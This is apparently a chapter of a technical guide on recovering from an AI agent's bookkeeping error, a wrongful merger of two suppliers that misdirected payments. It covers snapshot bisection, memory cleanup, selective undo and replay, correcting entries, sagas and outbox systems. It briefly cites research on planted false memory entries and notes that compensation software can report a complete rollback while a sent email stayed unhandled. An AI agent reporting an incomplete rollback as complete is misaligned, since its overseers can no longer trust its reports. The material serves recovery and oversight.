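Any employee on the list should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, because a wrong stop costs a few hundred dollars and waiting for a manager may take until Monday. Restarting it should require two people, including one from outside the team that runs the agent. The firm should also count false alarms and fix any check that keeps causing them, because staff who have sat through ten will be slower to act on the eleventh.

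### Searching the snapshots

Once the agent is stopped, staff can look for the last good copy. If the provenance log is intact and they know which row is wrong, they can find the time of the change with one query. If the log has gaps, or they know only a symptom, such as a total that is too high, they have to search for it.

The quickest way to find the last good copy is to halve the range repeatedly. Staff check the middle copy. If it is good, the damage came later, so they discard the older half. If it is bad, they discard the newer half. Suppose the distributor had 90 daily copies, dated 27 December to 26 March. The last good copy could be any of the 90, or there could be none, which makes 91 possibilities. Six checks can distinguish only 2^6, or 64, possibilities, while seven can distinguish 128, so the search takes up to seven checks.

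| Check | Copy | Date | Result | Last good copy is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 9 February | Good | 45 and 90 |
| 2 | 68 | 4 March | Bad | 45 and 67 |
| 3 | 56 | 20 February | Good | 56 and 67 |
| 4 | 62 | 26 February | Good | 62 and 67 |
| 5 | 65 | 1 March | Good | 65 and 67 |
| 6 | 66 | 2 March | Good | 66 and 67 |
| 7 | 67 | 3 March | Bad | Copy 66 |

If loading and checking a copy takes 40 minutes, seven checks take under five hours, compared with 60 hours for all 90 copies. Staff should load the copies on a separate machine with no connection to the bank or the mail system, because a restored copy may contain a payment run that is due to start. The distributor's mixed schedule of 54 copies needs only six checks, but old errors can be dated less precisely.

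### When halving gives the wrong answer

The method is reliable only if damage, once it appears, stays in every later copy. Suppose the agent had also merged the two Dales on 15 January, and an accountant had split them on 5 February without telling anyone. Copies 21 to 41 are then bad, copies 42 to 66 look good, and later copies are bad. All seven checks in the table miss the earlier bad period, so the search still ends at copy 66. That copy has both Dales in its supplier table, but it also contains three weeks of invoices posted to the wrong one.

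A later change can hide the damage. If Dale Valves had changed banks on 19 March and a person had entered the new account, the account number would be right in every later copy, even though the payments of 6 and 13 March had gone to the wrong company. A check of the account number alone would pass the newest copy. A better check compares every past payment with the account a person had approved as of the payment date.

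When there are several faults, a search finds the start of only the fault that its check detects. Suppose the agent also changed the payment terms of 40 suppliers on 10 February. A search for the merger still gives copy 66, which contains the wrong terms. Staff should therefore run all of their checks on the copy they choose, and search again for each new fault. In this example, the last copy free of both faults is copy 46. But 40 payment terms are quick to correct by hand, so copy 66 is a better starting point as long as staff know about the wrong terms.

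An unreliable check also ruins the search, because after one wrong result every later check is in the wrong half of the copies. If each check is right nine times in ten, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9^7, or 48%. Before relying on the answer, staff should repeat the checks on the copies on either side of the boundary. They should also check every tenth copy, which takes nine more checks and would reveal any fault that lasted at least ten days, including the one in January.

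### The agent's memory and instructions

An agent may corrupt restored records again if the memory or instructions that caused the error are still in place. An agent's memory is text that it saves in one session and reads in later ones. Suppose the agent wrongly noted on 2 March that Dale Valves now trades as Dale Valve Services. Restoring the supplier table won't remove the note, which is probably stored in a separate file or on the software vendor's servers. After a restart, the agent may read the note and merge the two companies again. Even with an empty memory, it could repeat the error if its instructions tell it to merge any duplicate suppliers it finds. Staff should therefore compare the agent's instructions, tool settings and model version with the last approved set before they restart it.

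Deleting the faulty note may not be enough, because the agent may have used it to write summaries, saved results or routines. Zhao and colleagues tested six memory systems after deleting, correcting or replacing a source. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions still depended on invalid information. Their method withdraws everything derived from the bad source, rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and returns an item to use only after tests. When the method had a complete record of which items came from which, none of the affected items stayed in use.

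That record has to be nearly complete. When the researchers removed 1% of its links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. Much of the memory also can't be rebuilt. Attempting every possible repair restored between 5.5% and 48.8% of the potentially repairable items, depending on the test. Format checks were as weak here as they are for ledgers. Used alone, they wrongly passed 88.6% of stale items.

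*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from memories somebody has already identified as faulty and follows the agent's log forward to every claim, plan, action and later memory that relied on them. The method keeps a result if at least one unaffected source also supports it. Then it deletes the faulty memories and repeats only the steps that affect the final answer.

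In 150 test cases covering shopping, travel and customer support, the method corrected the answer in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% for the next best approach, which used a model to judge what to repair. Wiping the whole memory corrected 40.7% and lost every good memory. But when the researchers asked the same questions again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the method's corrected cases failed, compared with 12.1% for the model-judge approach. For stale memories, which had survived a failed update or deletion, the figure was 78.1%.

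Repeating nearly every step of the agent's work cut these repeat failures to 7.1%, but it took 24 model calls per case instead of about six. A firm worried about a second misdirected payment should choose the broader repetition, since the extra calls cost far less than another month of wrong invoices. Neither version can undo an action outside the agent's own systems. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that at least lists such actions. When somebody retracts a belief, the system marks as leaked every irreversible action that relied on it, such as a refund.

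This all assumes that someone can tell which memories are faulty. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of cleaning a memory store that held 30 planted false entries, using a score that gives zero both for doing nothing and for deleting everything. Removing all entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Software that scans the content for signs of attack scored 0.036, because the false entries read like ordinary facts. Each memory should therefore record where it came from. The distributor could then remove everything the agent had learned from email 5502, the message that set off the merger.

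Restoring an old version of the memory is simpler if the firm has one. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory service that saves versions and, after a rollback, lets the agent read only the version that staff restored. The distributor could copy the agent's memory at 02:00 along with the database and restore both to the same moment, but the agent would lose anything useful it had learned since.

How the agent writes its notes also affects how much a clean-up destroys. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which removing 1% of the original conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarized four turns at a time. Repeated summarizing can also damage the notes without any outside fault. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and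 colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model repeatedly rewrote its notes on the puzzles, with the correct solutions available each time, and after ten rounds it solved only 52.6% of them. A firm should therefore keep the agent's original session records so it can rebuild the notes.

The agent may not need to keep notes on facts that are already in the database. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared stored notes with re-reading the current documents, using short hospital records and two small models. Every approach with stored notes used at least twice as many tokens as re-reading. With records of about 10,000 tokens, notes used fewer tokens in total than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but re-reading only the relevant documents used the fewest at every length. A supplier's entry is short, so the distributor's agent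 can look up the bank account every time and keep no note of it.

Before the agent gets write access back, staff should give it the 2 March email again on an isolated copy of the database that contains both Dales. One clean result is weak evidence, because an agent that still merged them in a quarter of attempts would pass a single test 75% of the time and ten in a row only about 6% of the time.

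## Restoring records while keeping legitimate later work

The last good copy of the distributor's records dates from 02:00 on 2 March, and by the afternoon of 26 March the firm has posted more than 7,000 further invoices. Staff can repair the ledger in five ways, which differ mainly in how much of that later work they preserve. A simpler example with only two accounts makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent post entries to its customers' accounts, and the agent puts 400 into the wrong one.

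| Entry | Balance of A | Balance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balances | 1,000 | 500 |
| The agent wrongly credits A with 400 | 1,400 | 500 |
| A customer withdraws 1,200 from A | 200 | 500 |
| Payroll credits B with 300 | 200 | 800 |

The correct balances are minus 200 for A and 800 for B. The customer had 1,000 and took out 1,200, so the customer owes the bank 200. Without the agent's mistake, the cash machine would have refused the withdrawal, but it paid out the money, so the bank has to record it. If the bank does nothing, its ledger overstates A by 400, and several of the repairs make that error worse.

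| Method | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restore | 1,000 | 500 | Loses the withdrawal and the payroll credit |
| Restore to a point in time | 1,000 | 500 | Loses the same two entries |
| Selective undo | 1,000 | 800 | Loses the withdrawal |
| Selective replay | −200, 200 or 1,000 | 800 | Depends on what staff replay |
| Correcting entry | −200 | 800 | Loses nothing |

### Going back to an earlier moment

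In a full restore, staff replace the damaged database with a snapshot and reopen it. They need only a good snapshot. The accounts return to 1,000 and 500, without either later entry. The customer could withdraw another 1,000, and a payroll program that finds no payment to B might pay the 300 again.

Staff can still restore the correct balances by re-entering both transactions from outside records, such as the cash machine's journal and the payroll file. Re-entering the distributor's invoices this way would take more than 350 hours at three minutes each. The copy of the damaged database that staff kept as evidence has the fullest list of what they need to re-enter.

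A restore may not undo every change. Kaya and colleagues scripted a mistake that created a new administrator account, then restored from backups made by following the vendors' minimum instructions. The new account survived on MySQL and MariaDB, presumably because the backup covered the application's data but not the user tables. After any restore, staff should compare accounts and permissions with the approved list.

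Restoring to a point in time also needs an unbroken change log from the snapshot to the moment before the mistake, but it saves the work done in between. In the bank's ledger, the agent's credit is the first entry after the snapshot, so there is no such work to save. No restore point gives the right balances, because every point that includes the withdrawal also includes the credit. Lomet, Vagena and Barga, in *Recovery from “Bad” User Transactions*, write that this kind of recovery leads to long outages and the "de-commit" of many valid transactions, which people often have to resubmit by hand.

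Restoring a file can erase good work, and the loss is easy to miss. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody edits one paragraph of a file after an agent has edited another. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the later edit. Comparing the result with the original would have shown a perfect recovery. After any repair, staff therefore need to check both that the bad change is gone and that the later good changes remain.

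### Undoing the bad entry and everything that relied on it

Selective undo removes only the damage and keeps the rest of the database in its current state. Jajodia, Ammann and Liu (2001), in *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks*, worked out the method for databases that an attacker has tampered with, and published a journal version in 2002. The method works on transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that the database saves together. The repair has four steps.

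1. Staff list the transactions they know to be bad.
2. A program goes through the log in time order and marks a later transaction as affected if it read a value that a bad or affected transaction had written.
3. For every item that a bad or affected transaction changed, the program puts back the last value that came from a clean transaction.
4. It leaves everything else alone.

The second step needs an exact definition of dependence. Write R for the set of items that a transaction reads and W for the set it writes. Felemban, Javed and colleagues (2018), in *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture*, say that a later transaction j depends on an earlier one i if

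(W of i, minus anything that other transactions overwrote in between) ∩ R of j ≠ ∅

Transaction j depends on transaction i if j read a value that i wrote and that no other transaction had overwritten by then. Dependence can also be indirect, so a transaction that read a value from j may depend on i too.

The agent's credit wrote to account A in the bank's ledger. The withdrawal is affected because it read A, both to check the balance and to calculate the new one. Payroll involved only account B. The repair undoes the credit and the withdrawal, keeps the payroll entry, and leaves A at 1,000 and B at 800. This makes A wrong by 1,200, three times the original error.

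The method assumes that whatever relied on a bad value should not have happened. This is right for a calculation, such as a total or a discount based on a wrong figure, but not for an entry that records an event. If the entry records a withdrawal, for example, undoing it does not return the money.

### What dependency tracking needs

An ordinary database logs what each transaction wrote but not what it read, and the second step requires the reads. Jajodia and colleagues describe two ways to get them. The system can log reads as they happen, or an analyst can study each type of transaction in advance and work out which items it will read. Advance analysis adds less overhead while the system is running, but it suits programs with a fixed set of operations better than an agent that writes its own queries. The distributor's provenance log records what its agent reads. It would also have to record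 what the payment run and every other program that uses the ledger read.

Some dependencies exist outside the database. An agent that read a balance of 1,400 in account A might have noted in its memory that the customer is well off, then offered a loan a week later without checking the balance again. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes that the system stop using such a belief unless it can derive the belief again from evidence that excludes the faulty premise.

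Tracking can also mark too much as affected. If a nightly report reads every balance and another program uses its total to set lending limits, one bad credit makes every lending limit suspect. *Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) deliberately allows some of this. When a stored procedure has two branches, the system treats both as having run, because repeating unaffected work only wastes time, while missing affected work leaves an error in the records.

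The repair takes longer as more transactions depend on the bad one. Felemban and colleagues illustrate this with a bank where a malicious user changes accounts X and Y. The administrator shuts down the database about half a minute later and finishes the repair in a little over two minutes. During that time, a customer cannot look at account Z, which nobody had changed. Their system divides the data into partitions that share as few rows as possible, so that damage tends to stay in one partition and the others can stay open.

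Luenam and Liu built a tool called ODAM that applies the approach of Ammann, Jajodia and Liu to a commercial database without periodically halting normal work. Repairing a database in use is harder than repairing a closed one, because new transactions may read damaged values before the repair reaches them. Felemban and colleagues' system instead briefly stops other transactions while it works out the extent of the damage.

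### Why the right answer is minus 200

Jajodia and colleagues also found a way to save some affected transactions. In one example, a bad transaction adds 100 to x and a later good one adds 10. The good transaction read x, so the basic method would undo it. But additions give the same total in either order, so staff can subtract the 100 and keep the 10.

The bank can do the same with account A by subtracting 400 from the current balance of 200, which gives minus 200. Strictly, the withdrawal fails the test, because a good transaction qualifies only if running it before the bad one would always have led to the same result. A withdrawal that first checks the balance would have failed with 1,000 in the account. The bank can still keep the withdrawal because the cash machine has already paid out, so subtracting 1,200 no longer depends on the balance check. No program can infer this from the reads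 and writes, so somebody has to tell it which entries record real-world events.

How the software stores each change matters just as much. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, defines undoing a past operation as producing what "would have happened" if that operation were removed and all later ones still took place. If the ledger stores "add 400" and "subtract 1,200" for an account that started at 1,000, undoing the first gives minus 200. If it stores "set A to 1,400" and then "set A to 200", undoing the first has no effect because the second overwrote it, so the balance stays at 200 and still includes the mistaken 400.

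Before restoring an old value, staff or a program should check that the row still holds the agent's value. Waghmare and Sufi built this check into a reverse update on the SQLite database. The update repaired the agent's mistake without changing a later edit to a different row. If somebody had since edited the same row, the update matched nothing and kept the later value. At the bank, "set A back to 1,000 if it is still 1,400" would change nothing, because A is now 200, and a person would have to take over. This check suits supplier addresses, which rarely change twice in a month, but not balances. *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own software, also found that selective recovery worked less well when later changes had touched the same structure.

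Undoing a change also requires the old value. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools built in three parts. The first saves everything needed to reverse a change, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves the tables and their contents. But the system discards the saved data once the agent's session commits, which is too early for an error that surfaces after 24 days.

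### Restoring and then replaying the good work

In selective replay, staff restore a snapshot from before the mistake onto a separate machine, then replay every logged change since then in its original order, except the bad ones. The method needs a complete log and a reliable way to tell which changes were bad. At the bank, payroll replays without trouble and B ends at 800. A's balance depends on exactly what staff replay for the withdrawal.

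| What staff replay | Final balance of A |
|---|---|
| "Subtract 1,200 from A" | −200 |
| "Set A to 200" | 200 |
| The customer's request, including the balance check | 1,000 |

The middle row shows a common mistake. Ko and colleagues explain it with a program that transfers money between accounts. The program reads the sender's balance, subtracts the transfer amount in its own memory and writes the result back. The database log contains only the result, so replaying it restores a balance calculated from corrupt data. The agent's 400 would still be in the account after the recovery.

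Ko and colleagues avoid this by having developers write such programs as procedures inside the database, which the system can rerun with corrected inputs. That works well for totals and reports. For the withdrawal, it produces the result in the last row of the table, because the rerun program finds only 1,000 and refuses the withdrawal. Staff should therefore rerun calculations but replay recorded events as fixed amounts.

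Automatic numbering causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent's bad invoice was number 5,011. If staff leave it out of the replay and the database assigns new numbers, the next good invoice becomes 5,011 instead of 5,012. A later logged command to cancel invoice 5,012 then cancels another customer's invoice, so the replay has to reuse the original numbers.

The system also saves time by repeating only the commands that depend on the bad one, and it was 10.5 to 693 times faster than rolling back and redoing everything in MariaDB. It also calculates a fingerprint of each table after every change. If a table's fingerprint during the replay matches the one from the same point in the original history, the two versions are identical and the system can skip the remaining work on that table.

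### ANCORA's recovery results

ANCORA, which traces database changes to individual web requests, also repairs the damage by selective replay. Peng and colleagues tested it on ten web applications, nine of them open source, using 20 attack scenarios based on published vulnerabilities. The recovery had to preserve legitimate traffic from up to 150 simultaneous connections.

The researchers counted a request as accurately recovered only if the set of operations restored for it exactly matched the true set. ANCORA reached 99.9% on this measure. With 150 connections, its average for database operations was 99.81%, compared with 24.18% for SANARE. Most of ANCORA's few errors occurred because the tool that records system calls dropped some events under heavy load. ANCORA also slowed responses and reduced the number of queries handled per second in normal operation by up to 17.8%.

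Recovery ran at an average of 110.7 database operations per second and 27.2 files per second. At that rate, replaying five million writes, which a database saving 200,000 changes a day would collect in 25 days, takes

5,000,000 / 110.7 ≈ 45,200 seconds, or about 12.5 hours

The estimate depends on the number of logged database statements, because the paper counts each one as an operation. A statement that changes 500 rows counts once, and an invoice that needs six statements counts six times. The rate also includes the fixed time to restore the snapshot. On average, 200 operations took 7.25 seconds and 1,000 took 9.03 seconds, so the extra 800 added 1.78 seconds. Replay alone therefore runs at about 450 operations a second, and five million would take a little over three hours.

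Speed varied widely between applications. By the same calculation, five million operations would take about 47 minutes at the speed of Joomla, a website-building program, and ten hours at the speed of Mongo Express, a database administration tool. The test databases were also small, and restoring 100 GB takes much longer than seven seconds. Machine time should still not be a problem for the distributor. Its agent's 2,000 changes a day add up to about 37,000 over the life of the Dale merger, which would take less than six minutes even at the slower average rate.

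The harder problem is knowing which changes to leave out. The researchers tested ANCORA on website attacks and marked the bad requests before recovery began. In practice, ANCORA relies on an intrusion detector or an analyst to mark them. An agent's wrong merges come through the same account and the same kind of request as its correct ones, so the distributor would have to find the bad runs before starting recovery.

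The accuracy figure also measures only how well ANCORA sorted operations into good and bad, not whether the replayed values were right. ANCORA filters out the malicious statements and repeats all the others as logged, including any that relied on corrupted data. In the bank example, it would correctly repeat the withdrawal, but the balance would end at minus 200 or 200 depending on how the bank's software had written the statement.

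### Correcting entries

The last method leaves the whole history in place. Staff find the bad entry and post a new one that offsets it, here a debit of 400 to account A. A's balance goes from 200 to minus 200, and B stays at 800. Nobody has to close the ledger, load a snapshot or repeat any work. Staff need to know only the bad entries and their amounts, but they have to find all of them. They also have to correct by hand whatever relied on the wrong balance, such as any interest the bank paid on 1,400.

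Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding a second entry that reverses it, even when they could simply delete the first. If a bank mistakenly credits an account that holds 1,000, the customer might withdraw 1,200 before anyone notices. If the bank then deleted the credit, its history would show a withdrawal that the cash machine should have refused, and an auditor would look for a fault in the machine. When the history keeps both the credit and its reversal, anyone can see why the machine paid out.

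Deletion also removes the record behind documents that a firm has already sent out. A customer may hold a printed statement showing 1,400, and the bank has to be able to reproduce that figure. If the bank has already closed the month in which the error occurred, accountants usually post the reversal in the current month, so the old reports still agree with the books. If the error is large, they may have to restate the old figures and disclose the change. Finally, if staff routinely delete mistakes, a thief's deletions are hard to distinguish from ordinary corrections.

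A good reversal lists the number of the original entry, the reason, and the person who approved it. It also reverses both sides of the original. The agent's credit to A must have had a matching debit somewhere, perhaps in an account for unexplained receipts, and reversing only one side would leave the books out of balance.

Suppose the distributor's agent had posted 12 invoices to the wrong Dale. Staff would restore the deleted supplier and the old bank account number from the provenance log, then reverse the 12 postings and post each invoice to the right company. These 24 entries would take a little over an hour, and the other 7,000 invoices would stay where they are.

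*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes software for agents built on the same idea. The system adds records to a log and never removes any. A compensation is a later record, and the system calculates the current state from the records still in effect. The original stays available for audit. The system also blocks a compensation that would leave other records without support, such as a refund when shipped goods still depend on the reservation being reversed. If the bank had registered the withdrawal as depending on the credit, the system would block a reversal of the credit alone, and a person would have to deal with the withdrawal first. The checks reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6% in one test.

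An intact history does not guarantee a correct balance, though. *EvoChain* (Faria, Matos and colleagues, 2024) lets users of a blockchain, a ledger that nobody can edit, cancel a transaction during a grace period by adding a cancelling one. This also cancels every transaction that depended on the original, and EvoChain treats a later change to the same object as dependent. On the bank's ledger, cancelling the credit would also cancel the withdrawal and leave A at 1,000, the same wrong answer as selective undo. With the paper's example grace period of one hour, the Dale merger would have been permanent long before anybody noticed it.

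Correcting entries work less well for records that do not add up to a total. Staff can't offset a wrong address, for example, so they overwrite it with the right one and rely on the log to keep the old value. The method also becomes unwieldy if the agent has corrupted thousands of entries, because the ledger fills with pairs that cancel out, and any report that counts entries instead of adding amounts will be wrong.

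### Restoring code

Code repositories keep their own history, so recovering the text of a program is usually easy. Git stores changes as a series of commits, and its revert command undoes a commit by adding a new one that makes the opposite change. If a later commit changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict and a developer has to resolve it. A revert without conflicts can still break the program, for example if a colleague has written new code that calls a function the agent added. Developers should run the tests after a revert.

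Moving the branch back to an earlier commit is riskier. Waghmare and Sufi tested an undo command that moves the branch back one commit. When a colleague had added a commit on top of the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk. Adding a check that the newest commit was still the agent's before undoing prevented this. In another test, an agent had committed while a merge was unfinished, and the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

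A team can also rewrite history to remove the bad commit, but this changes the identifier of every later commit. Build records and code reviews then point to commits that are no longer on the branch, and colleagues who still have the old history on their laptops may merge the bad commit back in. A revert avoids these problems. If the agent rewrote the history, those laptops may hold the best copy of what it removed.

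Correcting the source code does not change the program that is running. The distributor's billing system will keep charging wrong amounts until someone releases a corrected build or restores the last good one. ANCORA restores an application's own files from the original container image, a packaged copy of the program and what it needs to run. That works if an intruder altered files on the server. If an agent put the mistake into the repository, every image built afterwards contains it, so staff need an image from before the commit. That older image will also lack any good fixes the team has released since. Bills that the faulty version has already calculated need correcting entries either way.

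Even legitimate changes to a database's schema, the layout of its tables and columns, complicate recovery. Suppose a developer at the distributor split the supplier address column into street and city on 12 March. The program now expects two columns and the copy from 2 March has one, so the current program can't use the old data. Staff can run the old copy with the program version that matches it and export what they need, or they can update the copy by applying every schema change made since 2 March, in order, before using it. A selective replay has to apply the schema change at its original place in the sequence, because commands from before 12 March refer to the old column.

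If the agent's mistake was itself a schema change, such as dropping a column, a script that reverses it will recreate the column empty, and the contents have to come from a copy. PostgreSQL and SQLite can undo a schema change that fails halfway if it runs inside a transaction. MySQL and MariaDB cannot, so a failed change there may leave a layout that neither the old nor the new program can use. The distributor should store the program's version number and the list of applied schema changes with every snapshot, so that nobody has to work out the right combination during an incident.

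### Choosing a method

The choice usually depends on the number of wrong entries, including those that relied on them, and the number of good entries made since the first mistake. Correcting a wrong posting takes two entries, and re-entering a good one lost in a restore takes one. Correction takes fewer entries when good entries outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. In the Dale merger, correcting the 12 wrong postings would take 24 entries, while re-entering the good ones after a restore would take 7,000. The distributor can apply the steps of the following rule in order.

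1. If staff can re-enter everything done since the mistake within the recovery time objective, they restore to the moment just before it. This covers most loud deletions. If the change log is missing, they use the last good snapshot and re-enter a little more.
2. Otherwise, if they can list the wrong entries and the good ones outnumber them by more than two to one, they post corrections.
3. If there are too many wrong entries to correct one by one, they replay the good changes onto a restored copy, provided the log identifies the bad runs and records amounts instead of calculated balances.
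4. If the log cannot support a replay, they restore to the moment before the mistake and re-enter the rest from invoices, bank statements and other outside records, however long it takes.

Alongside these methods, staff can use selective undo more narrowly, on values that programs calculated from bad data, such as totals and discount levels, and then recalculate them. They should not let it remove records of withdrawals, payments or deliveries.

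## Dealing with actions that took effect outside the organization

The repairs in the previous section work on records that the distributor controls. By the time Dale Valves phoned on 26 March, the payment runs of 6, 13 and 20 March had sent money meant for Dale Valves to Dale Valve Services, and restoring the ledger could not bring it back.

### The output commit problem

A system can return to an earlier state, but it cannot take back what it has already sent to the outside world. Researchers in fault-tolerant computing call this the output commit problem. The standard solution is to send output only after saving everything needed to rebuild the current state. For example, a bank records a withdrawal on disk before its cash machine pays out, so the record survives if the power then fails.

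That works for crashes because the bank wants to return to the state after the withdrawal. After an agent's error, staff want to return to a state from before the output, and saving more data doesn't help. The only sure protection would be to hold each output until nobody could still want to undo the work that produced it. For the Dale merger, that would have meant paying suppliers almost three weeks late.

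A shorter hold helps only if somebody finds errors during it. With the average detection delay of 20 days assumed earlier, a two-day hold catches about 10% of errors, and a five-day hold about 22%. If better checks cut the average delay to two days, the same holds catch 63% and 92%. The distributor would therefore gain more from checking payments during the hold than from extending it.

### Four classes of action

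Staff's options for dealing with an outside action depend on who can still stop it. They can hold back an action that has not left the firm. They can cancel some actions within a limited period, during which the other party agrees to treat a cancelled action as if it had never happened. After that, they may be able to offset the action with a compensating one, such as a refund or a correction, which leaves both actions in the history. Some effects cannot be repaired, and the firm can only warn people, apologize or pay damages.

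| Action | Hold back | Cancel within a window | Offset | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Payment file still at the firm | Some bank transfers, for a few days | Recipient sends the money back | Recipient has spent it and is insolvent |
| Email | Message still in the outbox | Rarely possible | Correction to every recipient | A reader has learned a secret |
| Order to a supplier | Order awaiting approval | Until the supplier starts work | Return of the goods, for a fee | Pipe cut to an unusual length |
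| Tax return or other filing | Draft | Where the authority allows withdrawal | Amended return | A penalty, or a decision that relied on the filing |
| Physical action, such as a delivery | Van still in the yard | Driver turns round | Second trip to collect the goods | An injury or a flood |

Actions move to the right in this table as time passes, some faster than others. An email usually reaches its reader within seconds, so nearly all the protection has to come before sending. An order placed with a supplier may stay cancellable for a week. When staff discover a batch of wrong actions, they should deal with them in order of deadline, even if the most urgent one is small.

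Outside services rarely report these deadlines to the programs that call them. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each service should offer an "undo" call next to the original one and state the time limit and other conditions in its reply. A service that relies on others would pass on the earliest deadline. For example, a travel site that books a hotel with 24 hours to cancel and a flight with two hours would report two hours. This is a design for future services, and NaSh handles only files on one computer. Until services work this way, the distributor can look up each deadline and store it in the provenance log, beside the bank reference or message identifier.

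### Sagas

The idea of planned compensation comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a way to run jobs so long that other users cannot wait for them to finish. A saga splits the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, which take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If everything works, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If the step after Tⱼ fails, it runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

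T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the distributor's agent handles a special order by reserving a van, ordering the pipe and emailing the customer a delivery date. If the supplier refuses the order, the agent releases the van and nothing else needs undoing. If the agent had emailed the customer first, the customer would already have the date, and no compensating step could undo that. A saga should therefore leave the step that is hardest to undo until last, but this works only if there is just one such step.

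Compensation also doesn't undo every effect of the original action. While the van was reserved, the hire firm may have turned away another customer, and it may charge for the cancellation.

Agents make sagas harder to write because they choose their steps as they go, so a programmer cannot list every path in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call an agent makes. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it runs the matching compensation for each completed step in the log, starting with the latest. It takes the pairs of actions and compensations, such as booking and cancelling a flight, from the developer's settings or the tool's own description. If neither lists a pair, a language model chooses one.

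Perera and colleagues tested agents on three new problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. In one, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two to leave a clean result. With compensation software, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in eight of nine runs. The same kind of agent succeeded in none without the software, and in three when its instructions included how to recover. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job and its compensations in advance, succeeded in four.

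These are small numbers, and a stronger model did not make the software more reliable. With GPT-5.4, all three attempts at the three-person booking failed. Too much compensation is also a risk. In a separate test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM got stuck in a replanning loop and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a simulation these used only tokens, but real compensations, such as cancellations and refunds, are themselves actions outside the organization.

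The most serious weakness for a business is that the software assumes a tool has no side effects if it cannot find a compensation for it. It would therefore skip a sent email and could still report a complete rollback. The distributor should reverse that assumption and hand any step without a known compensation to a person.

### Holding effects back until the task passes its checks

Since nobody can compensate for every effect, two systems from 2026 delay the risky ones. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) sorts an agent's tool calls by whether the software can undo or delay them. It runs reversible calls, such as a refundable booking, at once and cancels them if the task fails. Changes to local files can wait until the end. It stores calls that nobody can undo, such as emails and transfers, and tells the agent that they are queued.

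When the agent finishes, the system closes the list of everything the task read and changed. It waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive, then sends the task's emails. If the task fails before the emails are sent, the system discards them.

The test used workflows that would fail for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a veto, after the agent had tried to send a message. A good system should send nothing in these cases.

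| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 messages it should have sent, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking everything. Two other methods matched it but needed more code for each tool. The last row matters most to a firm that wants to copy the design, because someone has to label each tool correctly.

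In another test, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 on 30 retail customer-service tasks and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks with no leftover effects, while most alternatives finished 0% to 7%. Returning to a checkpoint and retrying did about as well as Atomix, at 53%. Atomix therefore helps mainly by holding back actions that nobody can undo, and much less with ordinary recovery.

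*Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that also stores outside actions in an outbox, but checks the content of the task before releasing them. The system records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to a team channel. Each step looks normal, but the record connects the message to the key, so the system can stop the message even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text.

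The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. An unprotected agent caused the effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14 in time, noticed five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows from five kinds of risk, so this result is weak evidence about other kinds. On two sets of harmless tasks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one set, and 100% either way on the other). When somebody approved every flagged action, the average risky task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55.

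Neither Atomix nor Cordon, in its current form, would have stopped the Dale payment. Atomix does not check whether an action makes sense, and Cordon checks one task at a time. The merger finished successfully on Monday, and the payment run was a separate task in a different program on Friday. The distributor can still adopt the outbox. If the payment run writes its file on Thursday evening, a separate program can compare every bank account in it with the list of accounts a person has approved, and hold payments to any account not on the list. That check would have stopped the first wrong payment on the evening of 5 March, the day before it was due to go out.

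### Eight ways for outside effects to go wrong

Even a correct decision can cause problems outside the firm if a connection fails at the wrong moment. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight such anomalies. The examples here come from the distributor.

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A payment times out, the agent sends it again, and the supplier receives both |
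| Missing effect | A payment times out and fails, but the agent marks the invoice as paid |
| Orphaned compensation | A payment times out, and the agent claims back money that never arrived |
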